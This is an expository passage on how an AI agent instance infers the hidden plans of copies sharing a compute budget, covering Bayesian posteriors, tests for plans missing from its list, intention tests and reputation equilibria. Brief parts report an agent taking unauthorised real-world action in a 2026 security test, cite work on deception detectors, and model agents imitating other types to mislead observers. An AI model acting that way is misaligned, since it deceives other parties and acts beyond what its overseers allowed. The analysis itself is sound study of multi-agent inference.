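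Plans that differ more are much easier to tell apart. In the earlier example, an instance with a deadline took more with probability 0.9, and one without a deadline did so with probability 0.1. The divergence is 1.76 nats per round, and two rounds are usually enough. The divergence falls to zero when each action is equally likely under both plans in the situations that come up, and then no number of rounds will distinguish them (see the next section).

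### When predictions become correct

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy call the posterior used so far the product posterior, since it multiplies the probabilities of all the observed actions. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, they give conditions under which an agent that uses it will come to predict correctly (their Theorem 1). B must follow a single plan throughout the game, that plan must be on A's list, and A's prior must give every plan on the list a positive probability. Then for any margin ε, however small, there is a round after which

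P_A × (1 − ε) ≤ P_true ≤ P_A × (1 + ε)

for every future course of play that can really occur. P_A is the probability that A gives to that course of play, and P_true is its actual probability.

The result comes from a 1993 theorem by the economists Kalai and Lehrer about repeated games in which the situation is the same in every round. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy extended it to games in which the situation changes, for example when a budget shrinks overnight, by treating the changes as the moves of an extra player called nature.

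The theorem is about predictions, so A may come to predict B correctly without ever identifying its plan. It also gives no limit on how long learning takes, and Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy list finite-time error bounds for future work. For plans as simple as the sharer's and the opportunist's, the divergence gives a reasonable estimate of that time.

The condition on the prior is a form of the grain of truth. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies it to language-model agents and requires that an agent's prior never give zero probability to anything that can happen. Kang also doubts that such agents choose the best action against their whole posterior. In Kang's model, an agent instead samples one plan from its posterior and plays a best response to it.

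Kang proves that, if payoffs run from 0 to 1, the expected loss from this is at most the probability that two independent draws from the posterior would give different plans. For A, after ten rounds with one overdraw, that probability is 1 − 0.865² − 0.135² = 0.23. At odds of 20 to 1, it is 0.09. The loss approaches zero as A becomes certain, and Kang uses this to show that play eventually comes close to an equilibrium.

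### Plans that change during play

B's plan may change during the night, for example if its user sends a new message or a crash makes a deadline impossible to meet. A can model this as B switching between a few simple plans. This is more practical than treating "keep to its share until the crash, then take more" as one complicated plan, because there are far too many plans of that sort to list.

The product posterior can fail completely when B's type changes between rounds. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy give an example with two types that always choose opposite actions, where chance picks the type afresh each round. In the shared budget, one type would always keep to its share and the other would always take more. Once B has done both, each type rules out one of B's actions, so both likelihoods are zero. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero, which leaves A with no posterior.

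The 5% chance of a slip in the handwritten table avoids this, but A still adapts slowly. Each action changes the odds between the two types by a factor of 19. If B keeps to its share for 20 rounds and then switches to always taking more, A will still expect B to keep to its share until B has taken more 20 times and the odds are even again.

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy consider a sum posterior, in which the likelihood of a type is the sum, rather than the product, of the probabilities of B's actions under that type over all rounds. In their example, each type's sum grows by 1 in every round in which its action occurs, so the posterior settles at 1/2 for each type. This is a correct estimate of how often B uses each plan, whereas the product posterior estimates which one plan B has had all along.

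The sum posterior can go wrong even when the player's type never changes. In another of their examples, one type always chooses the first of two actions, and the other chooses between them at random. The player is always the first type. Each round adds 1 to the first type's likelihood and 1/2 to the second's, so the sum posterior gives them 2/3 and 1/3 however long the game lasts. The product posterior would favour the first type by 1,024 to 1 after ten rounds.

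It does even worse at distinguishing sharers from opportunists. Suppose B is an opportunist and A starts from even odds. On average, each round adds 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 to the sharer's likelihood and 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 to the opportunist's. In the long run, A's posterior probability for the true plan approaches 0.58/1.24 = 0.47, so A leans slightly towards the wrong plan. The sum favours the sharer plan because that plan assigns a high probability to the more common action, and its poor prediction of overdraws lowers the sum only slightly.

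Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy prove in Theorem 2 that the sum posterior finds the right mix if two quantities fall to zero as the game goes on. One is the average overlap, which measures the extent to which several types could have produced the same observed actions. The other is the average stochasticity, which is 0 if the types always choose deterministically and 1 if they choose completely at random. In the example with the limit of 2/3 and 1/3, the overlap is 0.75 and the stochasticity is 0.5. When the types are a sharer and an opportunist and B is a sharer, the overlap is 0.74 and the stochasticity is 0.4.

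The paper advises against lists of types that overlap heavily, because very similar types are redundant. A can't always follow this advice. Sharers and opportunists act the same way in most rounds, but over a long night the difference would matter to A's user. The guarantee also no longer holds if A allows for slips, because every plan could then have produced every action. In practice the damage from slips may be small. Suppose B's plan is always to keep to its share, the alternative is always to take more, and B would slip 5% of the time under either plan. The sum posterior then settles at about 0.9 for the right plan.

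Another remedy is to give recent actions more weight. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy did this with a sum posterior in which an action's weight falls with age and reaches zero after about ten steps. They tested it in a simulated foraging task where two players collected food on a grid and one switched between four simple rules every 10 to 20 steps. The agent with the weighted posterior scored significantly more per step than one with the ordinary product posterior. It also outscored an agent that used the product posterior on recent steps only, and did as well as one that always knew the current rule.

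The researchers also tested the method on visitors to a science exhibition in London, expecting people to switch between several simple behaviours. When 241 visitors played 20 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors, the agent won significantly more often than they did. Another 186 visitors played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the shared budget. The agent earned about as much as a rival learning algorithm, but the combined earnings of agent and visitor were significantly higher than with the rival.

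*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), which covers agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, lists two further approaches. One uses a neural network to look for sudden changes in the likelihoods of the types. The other moves beliefs back towards the prior. For example, before each round A could replace its posterior with a mixture of 95% posterior and 5% prior, which amounts to assuming that B draws a new plan with probability 0.05.

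The drift makes a large difference when plans are distinct. In the earlier example, the two plans are always keeping to the share and always taking more, with 5% slips and even prior odds. With drift, two overdraws in a row after a long run of fair rounds are enough for A to give a probability of 0.91 that B now always takes more. With the plain product posterior, it would take more than 20 overdraws to outweigh 20 fair rounds.

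If B could be either a sharer or an opportunist, the same drift keeps A's probability that B is a sharer from rising above 0.92, however many fair rounds A sees. A smaller drift would raise this limit, but A would then take longer to notice real changes.

A better model of when plans change should help. *Predicting Plans and Actions in Two-Player Repeated Games* (Mathema, Goodrich and Crandall, 2020) predicts the behaviour of S#, an algorithm that plays repeated games by switching between strategies called experts. Before each action, S# and its partner can send each other proposals. The paper uses a Bayes filter, which keeps a probability for each hidden state of the other player and updates it as that state changes. In each round, the filter updates the probabilities once after the proposals and again after the actions.

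In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the filter predicted S#'s actions with about 89% accuracy. It also identified, with about 88% accuracy, whether S# was following a "leader" plan, which punishes a partner that departs from its proposal, or a "follower" plan, which adapts to the partner. Mathema and colleagues set the filter's probabilities using what they knew of how S# works. An instance has a similar advantage with a copy, to the extent that it can predict how π would react to a crash or a missed deadline. But the instance may not know about the crash, whereas the filter had access to everything S# was responding to.

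### Several co-players with linked plans

If a third instance, C, shares the budget, C's actions may be evidence about B. Suppose the deadlines of B's and C's users are correlated in the same way as those of A's and B's users were earlier, and that an instance again takes more with probability 0.9 if its user has a deadline and 0.1 if not. An observer that has seen nothing from B but sees C take more should raise the probability that B's user has a deadline from 0.40 to 0.67. An observer that updates its belief about each instance separately would leave it at 0.40.

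Players' plans can also depend on each other while they change. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy describe two players who switch types at random each round but never have the same type in the same round. In the shared-budget example, B and C might be taking turns, so that exactly one of them takes more in each round. A separate sum posterior for each player correctly gives each type a probability of 1/2. But multiplying these probabilities gives every combination a probability of 1/4, so A would expect B and C to both take more in a quarter of rounds, although this never happens.

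The correlated posterior accounts for correlations between players' types. For each combination of types, it multiplies the probabilities of the players' actions within each round, then adds these products over all rounds. It converges to the true distribution of types under the same conditions on overlap and stochasticity as the sum posterior, so it has the same trouble with plans that are similar or random.

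The correlated posterior is also much larger. With 4 possible plans and 15 co-players, as in the largest teams that Paliskara and colleagues studied, separate posteriors need 60 probabilities, while the correlated posterior needs 4¹⁵, or more than a billion. A would have to model only a few links between co-players' plans that it has some reason to expect, such as those created by a deadline that applies to a whole department.

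### Why the prior matters after A has learned the plan

A's prior can go on affecting what A's user gets even after A has seen enough of B's actions that the prior no longer affects what A believes. In the earlier ten-round game with no slips, B either always takes more or starts to do so for good once A has. If A takes more in every round, its user gets 10 against the unconditional plan and 14 against the conditional one. If A keeps to its share in round one and then plays the best it can without breaking any cooperation, its user gets 9 and 30 respectively.

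A does better by starting with restraint if the probability that B has the conditional plan is above 1/17, or about 6%. Suppose A's prior is 3%, but B does have the conditional plan. A takes more in round one and sees B keep to its share. From round two onwards, A knows which plan B has, but B has already started to retaliate, so A's user gets 14 instead of 30.

In simulations by Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, an agent's prior over its opponent's possible types affected its long-term payoffs. The simulations used 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each, and ten ways of setting the prior. The agent had a list of ten types that always included the true one. It often identified the true type after 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases within 20. Yet some priors led to significantly different payoffs even in games of 10,000 rounds against opponents that were also learning, because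 the prior affected the agent's first actions and the opponent adapted to those, which changed how the rest of the game was played.

Looking further ahead did not always reduce the effect of the prior. An agent that plans far enough ahead can see that its opening was a mistake and steer play back to something better, if the opponent's plan allows it. But planning only a little further sometimes made the prior matter more, because differences between types that only show up later in the game began to influence the agent's opening moves.

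Some priors also had consistent effects across games. A prior that favoured the types against which the agent could earn most raised the agent's own payoffs. One that favoured the types that would earn most for themselves raised the opponent's payoffs, the total and the fairness of the result. Favouring a random half of the types made no consistent difference compared with a uniform prior, so it mattered which types the prior favoured. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy suggest that this works like optimism, because the agent starts by playing as if the opponent were a type its prior favours and quickly learns if it is not.

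### Testing for a plan that is not on the list

All of this assumes that B's plan is on A's list. If it isn't, the posterior won't reveal that, because it only compares the listed plans with each other. Suppose B actually overdraws in 15% of rounds, so it is neither a sharer nor an opportunist. After 400 rounds with 60 overdraws, the odds in favour of a sharer are about 300 million to 1. But a sharer would overdraw about 40 times in 400 rounds, give or take 6, and only about one sharer in a thousand would do so 60 times or more. A would be almost certain that B is a sharer, even though that plan fits the record badly, because the opportunist plan fits it even worse.

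Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy propose a test that A can run during the game to check whether a plan could have produced B's actions at all. To test whether B is a sharer, A would proceed as follows:

1. After each round, A adds B's action to a record. It also draws an action at random from what a sharer would have done in the same situation, and adds this to an artificial record.
2. A gives each record a score for how well it fits the plan. One possible score takes the probability that the plan gave to each recorded action, divides it by the probability of the plan's favourite action, and averages the result over all rounds. A fair round then scores 1 and an overdraw scores 0.1/0.9 = 0.11.
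3. A computes the difference between the two scores and averages it over the rounds so far.
4. A draws more artificial records, 50 in most of the experiments, and compares them with the first artificial record in the same way. This shows how large the differences tend to be when the plan is correct. A fits a curve to them that can be lopsided, since the differences are often skewed early in a game.
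5. If the difference for B's real record would be very unusual under this curve, with a p-value below 0.01, A rejects the plan.

A can also apply the test to its whole posterior by treating the weighted mixture of the plans as a single plan. If the test keeps rejecting the mixture, A can try a new list of plans or fall back on a cautious action. In the shared budget, the cautious action is to take more, which guarantees A's user at least 1 per round.

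The first experiments with this test used players whose action probabilities changed at random from round to round and did not depend on the other player. They covered 1,000 games of 10,000 rounds each, half with the correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. With suitable scores, the test made the right decision in nearly 100% of rounds, whether there were 2, 10 or 20 possible actions. A score that only compared how often each action occurred did very badly at rejecting wrong hypotheses, because random behaviours all look the same on average. Combining it with another score solved this, although one of the combinations was slow to reject them when there were many possible actions. The test took less than 10 milliseconds per round.

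The test did less well on players that react to the other player's actions, which A is more likely to face. It was generally right to keep correct hypotheses, but its accuracy on wrong ones was mixed, whatever the score. The test can only use situations that the testing agent's own actions bring about. If A never takes more, it will never see how B responds, so it can't reject a plan that is wrong only about that response. Accuracy improved significantly when the testing agent acted at random and so saw more of the other player's responses. It was still fairly low for players controlled by neural networks, some of which had almost the same action probabilities as each other.

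Games of 10,000 rounds are also much longer than A's nights. If a co-player overdraws in 15% of rounds, a simple count of overdraws would need roughly 240 rounds to have a 50% chance of rejecting "sharer" at the 1% level. In ten rounds, the test could catch only large errors, such as a supposed sharer that overdraws in half the rounds.

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019), which presents the same test, describes another limitation that matters for copies with private contexts. The test assumes that the other agent's behaviour depends only on information the testing agent also has. Suppose B takes more whenever its simulation reaches a checkpoint, which happens in about 30% of rounds. A can't see the checkpoints, so B's overdraws look random to it. "Opportunist" would pass the test and predict B's average behaviour quite well, even though B would stop taking more as soon as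 the simulation finished.

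## Different plans that produce the same actions

A cannot always identify B's plan by collecting more data, even if the plan is on A's list and B doesn't try to hide it. Two plans are observationally equivalent if they give every action the same probability in every situation A has observed. The likelihood ratio between them is then 1 in every round, so A's odds between them stay at their prior value.

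*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* has a simple example that is easy to adapt to the shared budget. B keeps to its share as long as A does. Each time A takes more, B has a 0.1 probability of responding by taking more in every later round if it is a lenient type, and a 0.5 probability if it is a strict one.

If A never takes more than its share, both types keep to their share all night and A learns nothing about which one it faces. If A starts from even odds and takes more once, and B retaliates, the probability that B is strict rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6. Both types always take more from then on, so the probability stays at 5/6 however many rounds follow. Each overdraw that B doesn't retaliate against multiplies the odds that it is lenient by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. But if A keeps taking more, either type will eventually retaliate, and A learns nothing more after that. If B retaliates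 only after the fourth overdraw, the probability that it is strict is 0.46.

A's predictions are still correct, because A knows that B will take more from now on, and A needs to know only that for the rest of the night. B's type would matter if B started the next night afresh under the same instructions. If B retaliated at the first overdraw, A would put the risk that one accidental overdraw ends the cooperation at 5/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.1 = 0.43, when the true risk is either 0.5 or 0.1. A long run of such nights would reveal B's type, since each would give A another chance to see how B first responds.

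### Goals and beliefs that explain the same overdraw

Two types can also act alike because a difference in their goals offsets a difference in their beliefs. Suppose A took nothing in round four because it was waiting for a file, and B takes more than its share in round five. B may count only its own user and expect A to come back and keep to its share. Taking more is then worth 5 to B, and keeping to its share is worth 3. Or B may count both users equally but believe that A's job has finished, which would leave A's user with nothing to gain or lose. B then values the two actions at 5 and 3 again. The noisy-rational model gives both types the same probability of taking more at every β (0.88 at β = 1), so the overdraw should not change A's odds between them.

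B's choice in round six can help distinguish the fair and selfish plans. A resumes work in round five, and B sees this at the end of the round. If B is fair, its probability of taking more than its share in round six drops to 0.27, as in the earlier table. If B is selfish, the probability stays at 0.88. Going back to its share therefore raises the odds that B is fair by a factor of about 6, while taking more again raises the odds that it is selfish by a factor of 3.3.

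This observation separates only these two types. A fair B might keep taking more because it thinks A's new activity is a process somebody forgot to stop, and a selfish B might return to its share because it fears retaliation. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states.

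Doering and colleagues trained a model to infer the preferences and beliefs of simulated pedestrians who walked to one of 24 destinations. A pedestrian who stops going to a café may have lost interest in it or may believe it is closed. The model compares ten trips from the pedestrian's history with five recent ones, and a break from a stable habit is the main cue for a false belief. Similarly, if B had kept to its share for weeks and took more just after A went quiet, a mistake about A's queue would be the more likely explanation. But the cue works only while preferences are stable, and a new message from B's user could change B's goal. The researchers also trained their model on the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences, and they do not claim that behaviour alone could reveal either.

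Anyone who knows an agent's goal can often work out its beliefs from its actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that researchers are frequently unsure of both an AI system's goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two could explain the same actions. In 2026 an agent in a cybersecurity test took unauthorised action in the real world, and the UK's AI Security Institute could not at first tell to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

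Some parts of a private context are much easier to recover than others. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) gave one model, Llama 3.1-8B, 36 profiles and had it play a grid-world game. Each profile combined one of four motives, such as wealth or speed, with one of nine moral outlooks. From the actions, classifiers identified the motive 98–100% of the time but the outlook only 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Helping another character was poor evidence of outlook because an agent might help out of duty or compassion, or because the rules required it. Exploitation was more distinctive, and the classifier recognised the most ruthless outlook 59% of the time. Increasing encounters that tested an agent's values from 30% to 81% of the grid raised one kind of classifier's accuracy only from 19% to 23%. A different kind reached the 34%, and a larger one might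 do better still, so this is not a proven limit.

Even complete knowledge of B's policy would not be enough to determine what B wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π, because a planner can return π whatever R is.

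For example, if B always takes more, it may want a large share and choose well, or it may want to leave the budget to A and always choose the worst possible action for that goal. A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second account, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner barely lengthens the description. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't come from observation. Both accounts give the same policy, so A's predictions are the same under either, but the difference matters if A wants to know what would be good for B's user.

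### When the goal is known but the situation is new

B's next action may be uncertain even if A knows B's goal and B is right about everything it has experienced so far. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how uncertain that action can be.

In their set-up, an agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to an internal causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors. An observer sees the circumstances, the agent's decisions and the resulting utility Y, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent is "grounded", meaning its internal model gives the correct probabilities for the outcomes of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched it. Then something outside the agent's control sets a variable Z to the value z. Many internal models fit the observations,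 and the observer has to predict the agent's decision without knowing which of them the agent has.

Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because it is suboptimal under every internal model that fits. If the observer can rule out all decisions but one, the agent is strongly predictable. By their Theorem 1, an agent in circumstances c is weakly predictable if and only if there are two decisions d and d* for which

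L(d) − U(d*) > 0, where

L = m · q / (q + r)

U = (m · q + r) / (q + r).

The observer calculates m, q and r for each decision from what happens when the agent chooses it. Here q is the probability that the circumstances are c and Z has the value z, m is the average utility in those cases, and r is the probability that Z has some other value. L(d) is the lowest utility that the agent could expect from d under any model that fits, and U(d*) is the highest it could expect from d*. When Z has some other value, nobody has seen what would have happened with Z set to z, so the observer assigns those cases a utility of 0 when calculating L and 1 when calculating U. The observer can rule out d* only if L(d) is greater than U(d*).

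The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that is also affected by blood pressure, Z. The AI must now treat patients who all take a second drug, which sets Z to 1. The table shows the proportion of successful treatments in the data, followed by the proportions that two possible internal models predict for the new patients.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
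|---|---|---|
| Observed, patients with Z = 1 (40% of the total) | 50% | 100% |
| Observed, patients with Z = 0 (60% of the total) | 33% | 33% |
| Predicted with Z set to 1 for everyone, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Predicted with Z set to 1 for everyone, second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the data exactly, but an AI with the first would choose treatment 1 and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. The models make the same predictions for the patients who would have had Z = 1 anyway. For the other 60%, the first model predicts that the drug will make treatment 1 work in two thirds of cases and treatment 0 in none, while the second predicts that treatment 0 will always work and treatment 1 never will.

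The theorem leads to the same conclusion. With no further circumstances to take into account, L(1) − U(0) = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and L(0) − U(1) = 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Neither difference is positive, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. In this simple case, q is the probability that Z has the value z, and neither difference can exceed the sum of the two decisions' q values minus 1. So if Z had the value z in less than half of the observed cases for each decision, the observer could not rule out either treatment, however one-sided the outcomes were.

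Something similar could happen with the shared budget. Suppose B has found that taking more does no harm on nights when the cluster is quiet. B might think this is because there is capacity to spare, or because A's user is usually away on those nights, and so far both beliefs have led to the same actions. But once an administrator starts clearing other people's jobs off the cluster every night, B will take more only if it holds the first belief.

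Watching the agent in several environments tightens the bounds. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer cannot rule out any decision if the agent learns only that something about Z will change and neither the agent nor the observer has any information about how.

Bellot and colleagues' main results depend on assumptions that A often can't make. The grounding assumption excludes an agent that is wrong about the effects of its decisions, such as a fair B that mistakenly thinks A's job has finished. Bellot and colleagues show how to relax this assumption. If the medical AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), the two bounds fall from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88. The observer must also see the utility that the agent is maximising. If the agent pursues something else, and the observer knows nothing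 about how it relates to Y, there are no useful bounds. The assumption of exact maximisation excludes slips, but an observer can allow for small ones by requiring the difference to exceed a margin instead of zero. Each of these relaxations makes it harder to rule a decision out. The theorem also covers only one agent making one decision, whereas B responds to A round after round.

### Fixing the supposed aim

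An observer may learn more by changing the situation than by only watching. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using such a change. An agent intended its action to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, provided that action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

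This definition refers to the agent's beliefs and utility, which an observer cannot see. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version. Let Γ(M) be the policy that the agent adopts in environment M, and let M′ be the same environment with the supposedly intended outcome guaranteed. The agent intended that outcome if Γ(M′) differs from Γ(M). They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses optimally under every such change and switches policies only when the new one is strictly better.

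In the earlier example, two instances both planned to take extra for three rounds, one to finish a simulation and the other to leave A short. Guaranteeing each outcome in turn, and checking which instance still takes extra, would tell them apart.

| Guaranteed outcome | B wants to finish its simulation | B wants to leave A short |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation will finish | B stops taking extra | B carries on |
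| A will be short | B carries on | B stops taking extra |

B may also have both aims, either of which would be enough to make it take extra. Guaranteeing only one outcome would then not change what B does, and A might wrongly conclude that B intended neither. The formal definition therefore allows the observer to guarantee several outcomes together, as long as none of them is superfluous. In practice there are too many combinations to try, since even five possible aims give 31.

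Ward and colleagues applied the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs towards a coin at the right-hand end of the level. One agent still ran to the end when the coin was directly in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer ran to the end. The test also worked on GPT-4. Told to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 stopped hinting once the user had said the word but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

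In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, or that the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence was meant only to hold the outcome fixed, but it also changed GPT-4's understanding of the text or its priorities.

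Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure how well an agent's policy serves a supposed aim. They calculate the highest and lowest probabilities of the outcome that any reasonable policy could achieve, and see where the agent's policy falls between them. Suppose B could make the probability that A misses its deadline anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and B's actual policy makes it 0.3. B's score is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25, which is weak evidence that it wanted A to fail. Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities, here 0.8, the scope of agency. If it were close to zero, B's actions would be no evidence of whether B had this aim.

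If the same actions serve two aims, a high score doesn't show which one B has. For example, taking extra serves both the simulation and a wish to leave A short. When there is little evidence, Cano Córdoba and colleagues vary the scenario and recalculate the score, which requires a model of the environment and the agent's complete policy.

### What a player can vary from inside the game

A can change its own actions and messages. It can take less than its share for a round, offer to run B's simulation on its own budget, or tell B how many jobs it has left. Each of these changes B's situation and may help A tell some types apart, though they have drawbacks that are discussed in a later section. A cannot change B's instructions, B's memory or the deadline of B's user, and the types often differ in these respects.

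A also cannot repeat a round. Ward and colleagues could give GPT-4 the same prompt with and without an extra sentence and compare the answers, but A meets one B with one history. After a provocation, A cannot observe how that B would have continued without one. If A can start fresh instances, it can make such comparisons, but only with the contexts it has thought of, which may not include B's.

A's own moves also tend to change several things at once, as the mention of C-4 did. A could take almost nothing to test whether B wants to leave A short, since A's user will then be short whatever B does. But B may conclude that A has finished, which gives even a fair B a reason to take extra, or B may revise its view of A's plan and respond to that instead.

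B may also not believe A's messages. Suppose A writes that its job is still running, and B takes more anyway. This counts against the explanation that B mistakenly thinks A has finished, but only if B believed the message.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses access to a model's internals to assess an agent's behaviour relative to both its internal beliefs and the true state of the world. This approach would help identify a B that is fair but mistaken, but A cannot see B's internal computation. B may also be imitating another type on purpose, in which case A's tests could mislead A further.

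### What shared weights add

Since B runs the same policy π, A can rule out any type that π would not produce under any plausible instructions. For example, if A has good evidence that copies of itself rarely retaliate at the first provocation, it can rule out the strict type and no longer has to answer the question that a million rounds could not settle.

Starace and Soule's experiment gives some idea of how much it helps to know the model. They trained classifiers on the play of Llama 3.1-8B, then tested them on three other models with the same profiles. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 59% and 64% on motives, and from 34% to between 11% and 22% on moral outlooks. An observer that has learned from copies of B therefore has an advantage. But even in the main experiment, where all the players were copies of one model, the classifier got about two thirds of their outlooks wrong.

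Because A and B share weights, A may also have part of the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing. A can compare its own instructions with its actions. If it usually follows its instructions, it has reason to reject the idea that B wants to leave the budget to A but always chooses the worst way to do so. This inference depends on how well A understands itself, and the evidence on self-prediction suggests that its understanding may be poor.

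A still doesn't know B's private context. Suppose z and z′ are two contexts B might have, and π(a | h, z) = π(a | h, z′) for every action a and every history h that comes up. Then A cannot tell which one B has, even if it knows π perfectly, and has to rely on what it knew before the game. Suppose A has records showing that, of the instances that overdrew just after their co-player went quiet, three quarters had wrongly concluded that the co-player was finished and the rest were selfish. If B overdraws just after A goes quiet, A should assign a probability of 0.75 to B having made the same mistake. A should keep that estimate at 0.75 if B overdraws again while A stays quiet.

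## Co-players that hide or reveal their plans on purpose

So far, B has followed its plan without considering what A would conclude from its actions. But B may know that A is watching and want A to reach a particular conclusion. An opportunist that will need A's help later in the night has a reason to keep to its share now. A therefore can't treat the probability that an opportunist takes more than its share as fixed. That probability depends on how the opportunist expects A to react, and A's reaction depends on how often A thinks opportunists take more.

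Game theorists solve for the actions and the beliefs together. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT game theory course, defines the standard solution, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, for games in which a sender that knows its own type acts and a receiver then responds. It consists of a strategy for each player and a belief for the receiver after every possible action, and it has to meet three conditions:

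1. Each type of sender chooses only actions that are best for it, given how the receiver will respond.
2. The receiver's response to each action is best for the receiver, given what it then believes about the sender's type.
3. After any action that some type takes, the receiver's belief follows from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule.

Bayes' rule gives no answer after an action that no type ever takes, so the definition leaves the receiver free to believe anything there.

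In a separating equilibrium, each type acts differently, so the action reveals the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike, so the receiver's posterior equals the prior. In a partly pooling equilibrium, some type chooses at random between imitating another type and revealing itself, so the receiver gets partial information about the type.

### A two-round reputation game

Suppose A and B play two rounds. In round one A keeps to its share, and B gets 3 for its user by doing the same or 5 by taking more. In round two A can lend B part of its budget. A sharer repays the loan with a favour, so A's user gains 1. An opportunist keeps the loan, so A's user loses 1 and B's user gains 4. A therefore lends if the probability that B is a sharer is at least 1/2. Sharers make up 30% of the population and always keep to their share in round one.

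If no opportunist imitated the sharers, a fair first round would prove that B was a sharer, so A would always lend after one. An opportunist could then get 3 + 4 = 7 by imitating, rather than 5 by taking more in the first round, so opportunists would start to imitate. But if they all did, the probability that B was a sharer would stay at 0.3 after a fair first round, so A would never lend and opportunists would gain nothing by imitating.

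In equilibrium, opportunists imitate with a probability x that leaves A exactly undecided after a fair first round:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x) = 1/2, so x = 3/7.

A must also keep the opportunists indifferent between imitating and taking more. It does this by lending after half of the fair first rounds, so that imitation earns 3 + 4 × 1/2 = 5, the same as taking more.

B plays fair in round one in 60% of these games, and in half of those B is an opportunist. Watching round one doesn't help A make better loans, because a loan is worth nothing on average when B has a 1/2 chance of being an opportunist. It does improve B's behaviour, because opportunists have a reputation to protect. Without that, 70% of players would take more in round one, but only 40% do. As a result, A's user gets 3 instead of 0 in three games out of ten, an average gain of 0.9 per game.

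The next table shows what happens when sharers are more or less common.

| Sharers in the population | Opportunists that imitate them | Players that are fair in round one | Posterior after a fair first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 43% | 60% | 0.50 |
| 45% | 82% | 90% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |

As long as sharers are in the minority, A's posterior after a fair first round is the same however many sharers there are, because opportunists imitate them more often when they are more common. Once sharers make up at least half the population, A is willing to lend without any evidence. Every opportunist then imitates sharers, and A learns nothing from the first round.

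How often opportunists imitate sharers also depends on how sure A must be before lending. If A's user lost 3 instead of 1 on a bad loan, A would lend only if the co-player were at least 3/4 likely to be a sharer. With 30% sharers, opportunists would then imitate them with probability 1/7.

### Reputation in longer games

*Lecture 9* (Wolitzky, 2024) defines a player's reputation as what its opponents believe about its type. The two-round calculation closely follows a model in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982). In that model, a monopolist faces a series of entrants, who decide one after another whether to enter its market and can see how it treated earlier ones. An entrant gets 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the monopolist gives way, and b − 1 if it enters and the monopolist fights, where b is between 0 and 1. A weak monopolist gets a (which is more than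 1) when an entrant stays out, 0 when it gives way and −1 when it fights. A strong monopolist prefers fighting to giving way.

If everyone knows that the monopolist is weak, it never fights. It has no reason to fight the last entrant, because there are no later entrants to deter. The last entrant therefore enters regardless of what happened before, so the monopolist has no reason to fight the second-to-last entrant either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier entrant, back to the first.

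A small chance that the monopolist is strong changes this. Let n be the number of entrants left, including the current one, and p the probability that the monopolist is strong. If p is below bⁿ⁻¹, a weak monopolist fights an entrant with probability

(1 − bⁿ⁻¹)·p / ((1 − p)·bⁿ⁻¹).

With p = 0.3, b = 1/2 and n = 2, this is 3/7 again. After a fight, the probability that the monopolist is strong rises to bⁿ⁻¹, here 1/2, and the next entrant stays out with probability 1/a. If a = 2, that probability is 1/2, the same as the probability that A lends.

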